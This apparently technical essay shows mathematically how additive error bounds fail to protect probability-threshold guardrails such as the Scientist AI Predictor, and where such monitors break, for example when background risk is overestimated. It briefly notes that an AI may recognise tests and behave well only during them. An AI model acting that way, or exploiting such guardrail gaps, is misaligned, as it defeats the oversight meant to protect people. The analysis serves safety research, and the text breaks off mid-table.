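# Relative and additive error in estimates of tiny catastrophe probabilities

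## A one-in-a-million threshold and two ways to measure error

Additive error is the difference between an estimated probability and the correct one, and relative error is that difference as a proportion of the correct probability. The choice between them rarely matters for events that happen fairly often, but it matters a great deal for events with a chance of one in ten thousand or one in a million, because an estimate can be almost perfect in additive terms and useless in relative terms. Some proposed AI safety systems depend on such estimates. In these systems, a model predicts the chance that an action will cause a catastrophe, and software blocks the action if that chance is too high.

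Suppose the software blocks any action whose predicted chance of catastrophe is at or above a threshold of one in a million (τ = 10⁻⁶). For one particular action the correct probability is p = 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand), but the model reports q = 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million). The additive error, |p − q|, is 0.0000999, or about 0.0001. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain when the correct figure was 30.01 per cent would have an additive error of about the same size, and nobody would notice. Here, though, the correct probability is 100 times the threshold and the reported one is a tenth of it, so the software releases an action that it should have blocked. The mistake shows up in the ratio k = p/q, the error factor, which is 1,000.

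A model that output zero for every question about catastrophe would have hardly any more additive error. Its error on this action would be exactly 0.0001.

### Odds, log-odds and relative error

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.01 gives odds of 1/99. Log-odds, also called the logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds.

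| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00010001 | −9.21 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001000001 | −13.82 |

In log-odds, the step from 0.5 down to 10⁻² is almost the same length as the step from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁶, about 4.6. In plain probability, the first step covers 0.49 and the second about 0.0001. Log-odds therefore spread out the region near zero, where each tenfold drop in probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3.

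In the running example the correct log-odds are −9.21 and the reported log-odds are −16.12, which makes the error 6.9. That number is the logarithm of the odds ratio, the correct odds divided by the reported odds:

odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)] = (p/q) × (1 − q)/(1 − p)

When p and q are both tiny, the last fraction is nearly 1, so the odds ratio is nearly p/q. For 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷, the odds ratio is 1,000.1 and the error factor is 1,000. The two measures can differ widely when the probabilities are near 1. If the correct probability is 0.999 and the reported one is 0.9, the ratio of the probabilities is only 1.11, but the odds are 999 and 9, so the odds ratio is 111.

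This matters in practice when a system reports the chance that an action is safe instead of the chance that it is harmful. In the running example, the correct value becomes 0.9999 and the reported value becomes 0.9999999. Their ratio differs from 1 by about 0.0001, so a check on probability ratios would miss the error. The log-odds error is still 6.9, with the sign reversed, because swapping an event for its opposite only flips the sign of its log-odds.

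Relative error, |p − q|/p, barely distinguishes bad underestimates from much worse ones. It is 0.999 in the running example. If the model had reported 10⁻¹⁰, the relative error would have been 0.999999, even though the error factor would have risen from a thousand to a million. An underestimate can never have a relative error above 1, because the reported probability cannot fall below zero. Overestimates can have much larger relative errors, such as 99 if the model reports 10⁻² for the same action. Relative error is a good measure for estimates that are roughly right (a value of 0.1 puts q within ten per cent of p), but the error factor or the log-odds error is more informative about bad underestimates, which are the ones that let catastrophic actions through.

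### The predictor and the guardrail

A guardrail checks each action or answer while an AI system runs and blocks any whose predicted risk of harm passes a threshold. Developers also test AI systems before release, but *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes such tests as spot checks. They can reveal problems, but a clean result may only mean that the testers did not think to test the dangerous case, or that the AI recognised the test and behaved well during it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes estimating a bound on the probability that an action would violate a safety specification in a given context, and using that bound to reject dangerous actions.

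The fullest version of the idea is the Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for such a system and argue that it would be safe, but they don't present a finished implementation. The system is built around a Predictor, a trained model that takes a question about the world and returns a probability. The Predictor pursues no goals of its own. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, does any planning and acting the application needs, and may also call on a separate AI agent that nobody fully trusts. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the system compares those estimates with thresholds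 people set in advance.

In the first step of training, software rewrites raw text as statements that are definitely true or false. If a company announces that its product is safe, the dataset records that the company made the announcement on a certain date, and the Predictor has to assess whether the product is safe. The dataset also records direct measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. This conversion is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating what people tend to write, including the goals and deceptions their writing expresses.

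The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which gives each hypothesis about the world a weight before any data arrive. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The posterior probability of an event is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights.

A simple example shows how an error factor of 1,000 can arise. Suppose two hypotheses about the patch survive the evidence. The leading one, with weight 0.999, implies that the patch is harmless, and the other, with weight 0.001, implies a one-in-ten chance that it sets off a catastrophic failure. The posterior probability of catastrophe is then 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. If a neural network learns nearly all of this correctly but assigns the unlikely hypothesis a weight of one in a million, its estimate will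 be 10⁻⁷. Its answers to everyday questions about the patch would still look excellent, because the leading hypothesis determines almost all of them.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior on every question. They also forbid any training signal that rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A Predictor can then forecast that an answer would move a market, for example, but training doesn't reward it for moving the market. They call this honesty, though an honest answer may still be false because the posterior can mislead when the data are thin or the prior is bad. In the running example, "correct" therefore means correct by Bayes' rule.

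In the paper's formal definition, a released prediction is a multiple of 2⁻ᴮ, where B is a fixed number of bits, so the available values are evenly spaced. With 16 bits, the smallest positive value is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so no positive prediction could fall below a one-in-a-million threshold. Representing 10⁻⁷ even roughly takes 23 bits. Storing log-odds instead would avoid the problem.

When the system is used, a designer specifies a harmful event in ordinary language, for instance that the system has escaped human oversight. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely that event is if the scaffold releases an answer and how likely it is if the scaffold withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the system outputs "noprediction" and can fall back on a safer policy. The running example simplifies this rule by comparing q directly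 with τ, which leaves out the comparison with abstaining. The design assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues note that a setting where withholding an answer is itself risky needs a separate analysis. The one-in-a-million threshold is illustrative, because they treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement for the designer.

Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but it does not settle whether the Predictor might make the mistake in the running example. The bound is strong because the theorem assumes that danger requires many coordinated errors. In one illustration, the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the full pattern would have a probability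 of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure as a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. The patch, by contrast, needs only one error on one question. The theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing power, and the paper relies on conservative margins and abstention to handle approximation error. Bengio had already listed how to correct for a learned predictor's mistakes as an open problem.

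### Where very low thresholds come from

Industries that can kill many people at once have long used numbers like one in a million, and aviation's are among the strictest. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the order of magnitude that a catastrophic failure condition should not exceed. "Catastrophic" means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limits for less severe failures are on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. The catastrophic limit is so low because a fleet flies a great many hours, and the failure should not be expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a given type.

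The circular, which is guidance without the force of law, sets a relative tolerance. A calculated probability three times the 10⁻⁹ limit may still count as "on the order of" the limit, and the FAA may accept a larger factor case by case. An additive tolerance of 0.0001 would make no sense at this scale because it is 100,000 times the limit. The circular also warns that a quantitative analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is this improbable, because the analytical process is uncertain.

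*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor designs keep the expected frequency of large-scale core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Public health regulators measure risk over a lifetime. For hazardous air pollutants, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses cancer risks of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed people and one in a million for the wider population. ICH M7, the international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities in medicines, associates a daily intake of 1.5 micrograms of such an impurity with an added lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000.

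None of these can serve as a threshold for an AI system until its units are converted. The threshold τ in the running example applies to each action. A system that took 1,000 actions an hour, each with a risk just under one in a million, would run a risk of about one in a thousand every hour, a million times the aviation figure. It would reach the annual meltdown figure after 100 such actions. The lifetime cancer risks also describe harm to one person rather than a disaster that strikes many people together. Bengio and colleagues address the same problem within a single deployment by setting one limit for each released answer and another for the deployment as a whole, since many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a larger risk.

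Few numerical proposals exist for AI catastrophe itself. The press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is a thousand times stricter than the American design figure. He gives no period for the extinction figure, though the comparison suggests a year. Russell adds that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of roughly one in a thousand on that scale. The technology executives quoted in the same article put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent, but they also give no period, so we can't tell how far their estimates differ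 from his.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and argues that regulators, not engineers, should set it after public deliberation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do define catastrophic risk, but by the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

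*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the thresholds that AI developers publish as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer networks. xAI's framework gives figures for severity (more than one hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage), but for likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and non-trivial". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores it zero on whether it states risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. Better capability tests would not by themselves supply the missing probabilities because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, they measure what a model can do and not the risk it poses.

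*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues for common misuse thresholds based on expected harm. For each route to an attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success would cause. It works through cyberattacks with illustrative values and concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin for a number. Because expected harm is a product, an error in the probability changes the result by the same factor. If a catastrophe costs $1 billion and the correct probability that an action causes it is 10⁻⁴, the expected loss is $100,000. If a predictor reports 10⁻⁷ instead, the calculated loss is $100.

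## Deciding how large an error the decision can bear

Whether an expected loss of $100,000 is too much depends on what the action is worth. Let B be the benefit of releasing the action and C the cost of the catastrophe, in the same units. Refusing gains nothing and loses nothing. Releasing gains B and, with probability p, costs C, so its expected value is B − pC. The action is worth releasing only if

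p < τ = B/C

If a catastrophe costs $1 billion, the right threshold is one in a million for an action worth $1,000 and one in a billion for an action worth $1. A designer who picks one in a million without thinking about costs has still treated a catastrophe as a million times worse than losing the benefit of one action.

Medical researchers reverse the same calculation to infer the relative harms from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at 20 per cent are 4 to 1. The paper's formula uses odds because a biopsy is unnecessary only when there is no cancer. The guardrail's formula would also use odds if a catastrophe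 wiped out the benefit of the action, but at one in a million the difference between odds and probability is negligible.

Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a choice between two options depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both B and C leaves τ unchanged. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, and recommends measuring them all from the state of affairs before the decision. Refusing therefore scores zero here, whether or not the action would have been catastrophic. The stakes can also differ from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment, so it should tolerate less risk of fraud on large payments than on small ones. A guardrail with a single τ for every action ignores such differences.

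### What a wrong decision costs

If the guardrail releases an action it should have refused, the expected loss is pC − B, which equals B(p/τ − 1). In the running example p is 100 times τ, so the loss is 99B, or $99,000 if the action is worth $1,000. If the guardrail refuses an action it should have released, the expected loss is B(1 − p/τ), which is at most B.

| Correct probability p | p/τ | Wrong decision | Expected loss |
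|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | refuse | 0.99B |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | refuse | 0.5B |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | release | B |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | release | 99B |
| 10⁻² | 10,000 | release | 9,999B |

An overestimate, however large, loses at most the benefit B of one action, while the loss from an underestimate is limited only by C. When the reported probability is just below τ and too low by a factor of k, the correct probability is almost kτ and the loss is almost (k − 1)B. A designer who will accept a loss of at most B on any single release therefore needs a predictor that never underestimates by more than a factor of two near the threshold.

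If the predictor is worse than that but its error factor k has a known limit, the designer can divide the threshold by that limit. If k never exceeds 1,000, the guardrail would release only actions with a reported probability below 10⁻⁹, so it would block the action in the running example. But it would also block harmless actions with reported probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. Each of those refusals loses at most B, so 99 of them lose no more than the one wrong release.

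*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) studies the same kind of caution when the error is additive. In its example, treating a patient is worthwhile at a risk of 5 per cent or more, because the benefit of treating someone who needs it is 19 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. A patient with a predicted risk of 4 per cent should go untreated if the predictions are perfect. If they might be somewhat off, it makes sense to treat, because the loss from an underestimate would be much larger than the loss from an overestimate. Rothblum and Yona derive the threshold that minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the utility lost compared with the best threshold in hindsight. In tests on traumatic brain injury data, they found realistic cases where the more cautious threshold did better.

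If the threshold τ is 5 per cent, a designer can allow for an additive error of one percentage point and still have a usable threshold. If τ is one in a million, a guardrail that allows for an additive error of 0.0001 would have to refuse everything, because the correct probability could be 100 times τ even when the reported probability is zero. The additive safety margin that Bengio and colleagues propose for threshold decisions in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI has the same problem.

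A predictor that usually overestimates the probability of harm isn't enough either. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues simulated a guardrail that uses the highest harm probability given by any theory in a set of plausible ones. When that set was small, the guardrail still often overestimated harm across all actions taken together, but it usually underestimated harm for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5.

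### An error in the odds survives new evidence

A guardrail's predictor will often update its estimate as information arrives. In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose engineers install the patch on a copy of the network, and the copy fails in a way that is 10,000 times more probable if the patch would cause a catastrophe. The correct odds rise from about 10⁻⁴ to about 1, a probability of 0.5. The reported odds rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, a probability of about 0.001. The additive error has grown from 0.0001 to about 0.5, even though the predictor updated correctly on the new evidence.

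| Likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Reported probability | Additive error | p/q | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10² | 0.0099 | 0.00001 | 0.0099 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 10⁴ | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 501 | 1,000 |
| 10⁶ | 0.990 | 0.091 | 0.90 | 10.9 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1,000 |

As evidence accumulates, the additive error grows and then shrinks, and p/q falls from 1,000 almost to 1. The odds ratio stays the same because the evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. To reach the probability it should have had, the predictor would need extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Ten more independent warnings would provide about that much if each were twice as probable when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't.

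The same is true when a predictor spreads its probability over many hypotheses. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) gives a short proof. Updating multiplies the correct and reported weights of each hypothesis by the same likelihood, then rescales each set of weights to sum to one. The rescaling changes the ratio of correct to reported weight by the same constant for every hypothesis. That constant cancels when the largest ratio is divided by the smallest, so the quotient is the same before and after the update. Its logarithm is the Hilbert distance, which *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (2026) describes as the largest change in the odds between any pair of outcomes. With only two outcomes, this distance is the size of the log-odds error. More evidence can't shrink the distance, so something else has to change the ratios, such as mixing other probabilities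 into the estimates.

*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) considers sets of priors defined by a lower and an upper bound on the relative weight of each hypothesis. Updating multiplies both bounds by the likelihood, so the posteriors form a set of the same kind, with the same ratio between the upper and lower bounds for each hypothesis.

Two priors that are close in additive terms, however, can produce posteriors that are far apart. For example, one prior might give the correct hypothesis a weight of 0.001, while a second gives it zero and is otherwise the same apart from rescaling. The probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most 0.001. With enough data, the first posterior will settle on the correct hypothesis, but the second will still give it zero, so the additive difference will approach 1. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian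 Inverse Problems* (2019) describes more generally how posteriors become more sensitive to small changes in the prior as data accumulate or become more accurate. That paper relied on upper bounds, and *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) adds lower bounds that support the same conclusion.

Statisticians had noticed the contrast earlier. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) cites a 1995 result by Gustafson and Wasserman that slightly contaminating a prior could have a disproportionately large additive effect on the posterior, growing exponentially with the number of parameters. In 2012 Smith and Rigat showed that the posteriors converge if the priors are close in a distance based on ratios.

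### A million releases a day

If a system releases a million actions a day, each with a reported catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁷, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a day. If the correct probability is 10⁻⁴, the expected number is 100 a day. Nobody would keep the system running after the first catastrophe, so the time until the first is more informative than the daily number. A designer who believed the reported figure would expect it after about ten days. On the correct figure, it would be expected after about 10,000 releases, or a little over 14 minutes.

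The underestimate can matter even if it affects only a few actions. Suppose the predictor assigns a risk of 10⁻⁷ to every action, which is correct for 999 in a thousand, but the remaining one has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The underestimated actions add another 0.1 expected catastrophes a day, doubling the total.

Even with perfect predictions, a million releases a day, each just under the one-in-a-million threshold, would lead to about one expected catastrophe a day. Under the formula τ = B/C, this breaks even, because a million benefits of size B equal one loss of size C. That may be reasonable for an insurable loss, but not for a disaster that ends the enterprise or kills a great many people. For such a disaster, the designer needs a limit on the total risk. If that limit is one in a thousand over a year, and the system releases 365 million actions in that time, the average risk per action can be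 only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹².

### Limiting the rise in log-odds

Earlier proposals for Bayesian guardrails used an absolute threshold. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the Scientist AI rejects another system's output if the estimated risk is above a set level. The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues instead withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more. If b is the predicted probability of harm when the system withholds the answer and r is the probability when it releases the answer, the rise is

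logit(r) − logit(b)

and counts as zero if it is negative. Both estimates concern interventions: the Predictor considers what would happen if the scaffold released this particular answer, with the rules for all other answers unchanged. The formal definition also clips probabilities away from 0 and 1 to keep the log-odds finite.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if running the guarded system, rather than having it abstain on every question, raises the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe, the limit for the whole deployment. They calculate this rise from the correct posterior, which a real system can only approximate, so A_safe is a standard for their theorem that the software cannot check directly.

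With α = 0.1, the rule lets a release raise the odds of harm by up to about 10.5 per cent. That allows an increase of about 10⁻⁵ over a background risk of 10⁻⁴, but only about 10⁻¹⁰ over a background risk of 10⁻⁹. The next table compares this rule with two absolute limits of 10⁻⁶, one on the total risk after release and the other on the risk that the release adds.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Log-odds rule (α = 0.1) | Total risk below 10⁻⁶ | Added risk below 10⁻⁶ |
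|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | withhold | release | release |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | release | withhold | withhold |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | release | withhold | release |

A limit on total risk fails when the background risk already exceeds it, because it then blocks every answer, even the one in the last row, which would halve the risk. The log-odds rule handles that case, but it is too strict in safe settings and too lax in risky ones. If a catastrophe does a million times as much harm as an answer does good, the rule blocks the answer in the first row, whose expected harm is a thousandth of its benefit, but allows the answer in the second row, whose expected harm is five times its benefit.

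A limit on added risk fits the cost calculation best, since refusing an answer doesn't remove the background risk. Anterola and colleagues likewise separate baseline harm from the harm that AI adds. In their illustrative figures for cyberattacks in June 2026, public access to the most advanced models exceeded the acceptable range, and only use inside the developer's company was clearly below it. But a limit on added risk requires subtracting two numbers that may be nearly equal. To tell whether a release adds 10⁻⁶ to a background of 10⁻⁴, the predictor has to distinguish 0.000100 from 0.000101, so a relative error of even one per cent in either estimate can reverse the answer.

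The log-odds rule tolerates some large errors, because a factor that affects both estimates cancels. Suppose the correct risk is 10⁻⁹ if the system withholds an answer and 10⁻⁴ if it releases it, and the Predictor estimates both a thousand times too low, as 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁷. The rise in log-odds is 11.5 either way, so the system withholds the answer. Under an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶, the system would have released it. However, overestimating the background risk, which would be harmless under a limit on total risk, can cause the log-odds rule to fail. If the Predictor estimates 10⁻⁷ for withholding as well as for releasing, the rise is zero and the system releases the answer.

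Repeated releases are a further difficulty because the context for each estimate may include earlier answers, so each rise may start from a background that those answers have already raised. If 200 releases each add just under 0.1 to the log-odds, and the rises add up, the total is almost 20, which would take a risk of 10⁻⁹ to about one in three. If each release adds 10⁻⁶ instead, the log-odds rise by only 0.0002 in total. Bengio and colleagues accept that a concrete design must establish how the individual rises relate to the total. They suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, either in fixed shares or through a running risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

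### When additive error is the right measure

For bets at moderate odds, additive error is what matters. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.5001 and a predictor reports 0.5, someone who trusts the report has no reason to prefer heads. If they call tails, they win 49.99 per cent of the time instead of 50.01 per cent. On a $1 prize, the mistake costs them $0.0002 on average, twice the additive error.

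Expected calibration error is the average additive gap between reported probabilities and the frequencies with which events actually follow them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) sets out a theorem that applies to every decision with payoffs from 0 to 1. A person who acts on the predictions as if they were correct loses at most twice the expected calibration error, compared with the best way of using the same predictions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) illustrates this kind of guarantee with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, where the forecaster doesn't need to know how much each person minds getting wet.

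The possible loss grows in proportion to the range of payoffs, though. For the guardrail, the best outcome is B and the worst is B − C, so the range is C, or a million times B. If the predictor made the running example's error on every action, the calibration error would be about 0.0001, and the theorem would limit the expected loss to about 200B per action. The actual loss of 99B is within that limit.

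Additive error is also the right measure for total expected harm, because the expected number of catastrophes is the sum of the individual probabilities. If one action has a risk of 0.01 and 999 others have a risk of 10⁻⁹ each, underestimating those 999 risks by a factor of a thousand lowers the total by about 0.000001, which is negligible next to 0.01. But the tolerance for each action must shrink as the number of actions grows. Estimating the daily total for a million releases to within 0.1 catastrophes requires errors that average less than 10⁻⁷ per release, a thousand times smaller than the error in the running example.

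## Checking what a bound on distance guarantees at the threshold

A theorem about a trained predictor usually bounds the distance between the correct distribution over all outcomes, P, and the predictor's distribution, Q. It seldom deals directly with the one probability that a guardrail compares with its threshold. To find out what such a theorem guarantees at a threshold τ, a developer can merge the outcomes into two, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", so that P becomes (p, 1 − p) and Q becomes (q, 1 − q). The developer then sets p equal to τ and solves for the smallest q that satisfies the claimed bound.

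That smallest q is the highest release cutoff the theorem can support. If a predictor obeys the bound, its estimate for any action whose correct probability is τ or more is at least q, so a lower estimate proves that the action's correct probability is below τ. If the smallest q is zero, no estimate can be lower, and the guardrail has to refuse every action.

The merging step relies on the data-processing inequality, under which combining outcomes never increases the distance between two distributions. Suppose the software patch could repair the fault, do nothing, interrupt a service or cause a catastrophe. Merging the first three outcomes discards any difference between P and Q in the relative probabilities of those three. If the relative probabilities were the same, the distance doesn't change. A general bound doesn't exclude that case, so the two-outcome calculation gives the exact worst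 case. The calculation assumes that the bound holds for the particular question, which is a stronger condition than a bound on the average over many questions.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x. Equivalently, it is the largest difference P(A) − Q(A) for any event A, which is the form used in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024). A bound of ε therefore gives |p − q| ≤ ε, so q can be as low as p − ε, or zero if ε is larger than p. When p is one in a million, the distance must be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to guarantee that q is at least half of p, and a distance of 10⁻⁶ allows the predictor to report zero.

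Bounding the distance over many actions together still allows large relative errors. Avital, Kontorovich and Salafatinos (2026), in *TV over Bernoulli Products*, study n independent events whose probabilities are all at most 1/n² under both distributions. They prove that the total variation distance between the joint distributions lies between a quarter of the summed additive errors and the full sum. The running example, repeated for 100 independent actions, just meets the 1/n² condition. The additive errors sum to 0.00999, so the distance is below 0.01, even though the predictor underestimates all 100 risks by a factor of 1,000.

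### KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), weighted by the correct probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, gives the two-outcome version and shows that the full divergence is always at least as large:

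d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

When p and q are tiny, the divergence is very close to p(ln k − 1 + 1/k), where k is the error factor p/q. Setting k = 2 gives 0.193p, so guaranteeing that q ≥ p/2 when p is one in a million requires a divergence of no more than about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

| Bound on KL(P‖Q), in nats | Smallest q when p = 10⁻⁶ | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
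| 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 |
| 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 60,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 7 × 10⁴³ |

Once the bound is larger than the true probability p, the error factor it allows grows exponentially, roughly as e^(1 + bound/p). A divergence bound of 10⁻⁵ nats would hold the reported chance of heads for a fair coin to within about 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent, but it would permit a report of 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for a catastrophe whose true probability is one in a million. The error can be this large because the divergence is an average of log ratios, in which the catastrophe's log ratio has a weight of only one millionth.

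Proofs often bound the KL divergence and then convert it to total variation with Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality is a poor way to get a guarantee at the threshold. Using it to bound the total variation distance by 5 × 10⁻⁷ would take a KL divergence of 5 × 10⁻¹³, almost 400,000 times smaller than the two-outcome formula requires. A KL divergence of 10⁻⁵ gives a total variation bound of 0.0022, which would allow a report of zero. Kontorovich notes that the upper and lower bounds of this type can be arbitrarily far apart. A developer who has a KL bound should therefore put it directly into the two-outcome formula.

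The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(Q‖P) weights the log ratios by the predictor's probabilities, so an outcome that the predictor gives zero probability contributes nothing. If p is one in a million and q is zero, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but KL(Q‖P) is only about 10⁻⁶ nats. Any bound on KL(Q‖P) at or above that value therefore allows the predictor to give the catastrophe zero probability.

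### Squared Hellinger, chi-squared and Rényi divergence

The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

H² = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

For a rare event, the squared Hellinger distance is close to ½(√p − √q)². When p is one in a million, a bound of about 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ guarantees that q ≥ p/2. A report of zero has a squared distance of about p/2, so a bound slightly above 5 × 10⁻⁷ allows even that report. These figures follow Verdú's definition, which includes the factor of ½. Kontorovich omits it, which would double both figures.

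The chi-squared divergence divides each squared difference by the predictor's probability:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x)

For two outcomes, the chi-squared divergence is (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)]. Dividing by q makes it more sensitive than KL to severe underestimates. If the divergence is at most c, the true probability p can't exceed the estimate q by more than a factor of about 2 + c/p. When p is one in a million, a chi-squared bound of 10⁻⁵ therefore limits the factor to 12, while a KL bound of 10⁻⁵ nats allows 60,000. Guaranteeing a factor of two still requires a chi-squared bound of 5 × 10⁻⁷, because c has to shrink along with p.

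Rényi divergence is a family of measures, one for each order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows it gives more weight to the largest ratios. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves the data-processing inequality for every order from zero to infinity, so the merging step is valid for all of them. For orders above 1, dropping every term of the sum except the catastrophe leaves p^α q^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D), where D is the bound. Solving for the error factor gives

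p/q ≤ e^D × (1/p)^(1/(α−1))

Unlike e^D, the other factor depends on how rare the event is. For a one-in-a-million event, it is a million at order 2, about 4 at order 11 and 1.15 at order 100. A high-order Rényi bound therefore comes close to guaranteeing a ratio, while a low-order one does not.

### Max-divergence

At infinite order the second factor disappears, and the divergence becomes the max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest ratio P(E)/Q(E) over all events E. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes it as a worst-case counterpart of KL divergence. If the max-divergence is at most D, then q ≥ pe^(−D). A bound of ln 2, about 0.69, therefore guarantees that q is at least half of p, whether p is one in ten or one in a billion.

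This controls only underestimates. To control errors in both directions, *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) uses the largest absolute difference between ln P(x) and ln Q(x), and calls it the logarithmic variation distance by analogy with total variation. Checking individual outcomes is enough, because if P(x) is at most twice Q(x) for every outcome, the probability of any set of outcomes under P is also at most twice its probability under Q.

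For each measure, the middle columns of the next table give the largest bound that guarantees q ≥ p/2, and the last column gives the distance in the running example, where p = 10⁻⁴ and q = 10⁻⁷. A bound at or above that distance does not rule out this error.

| Measure | Bound needed at p = 10⁻⁶ | Bound needed at p = 10⁻⁹ | Distance in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
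| KL(P‖Q) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00059 |
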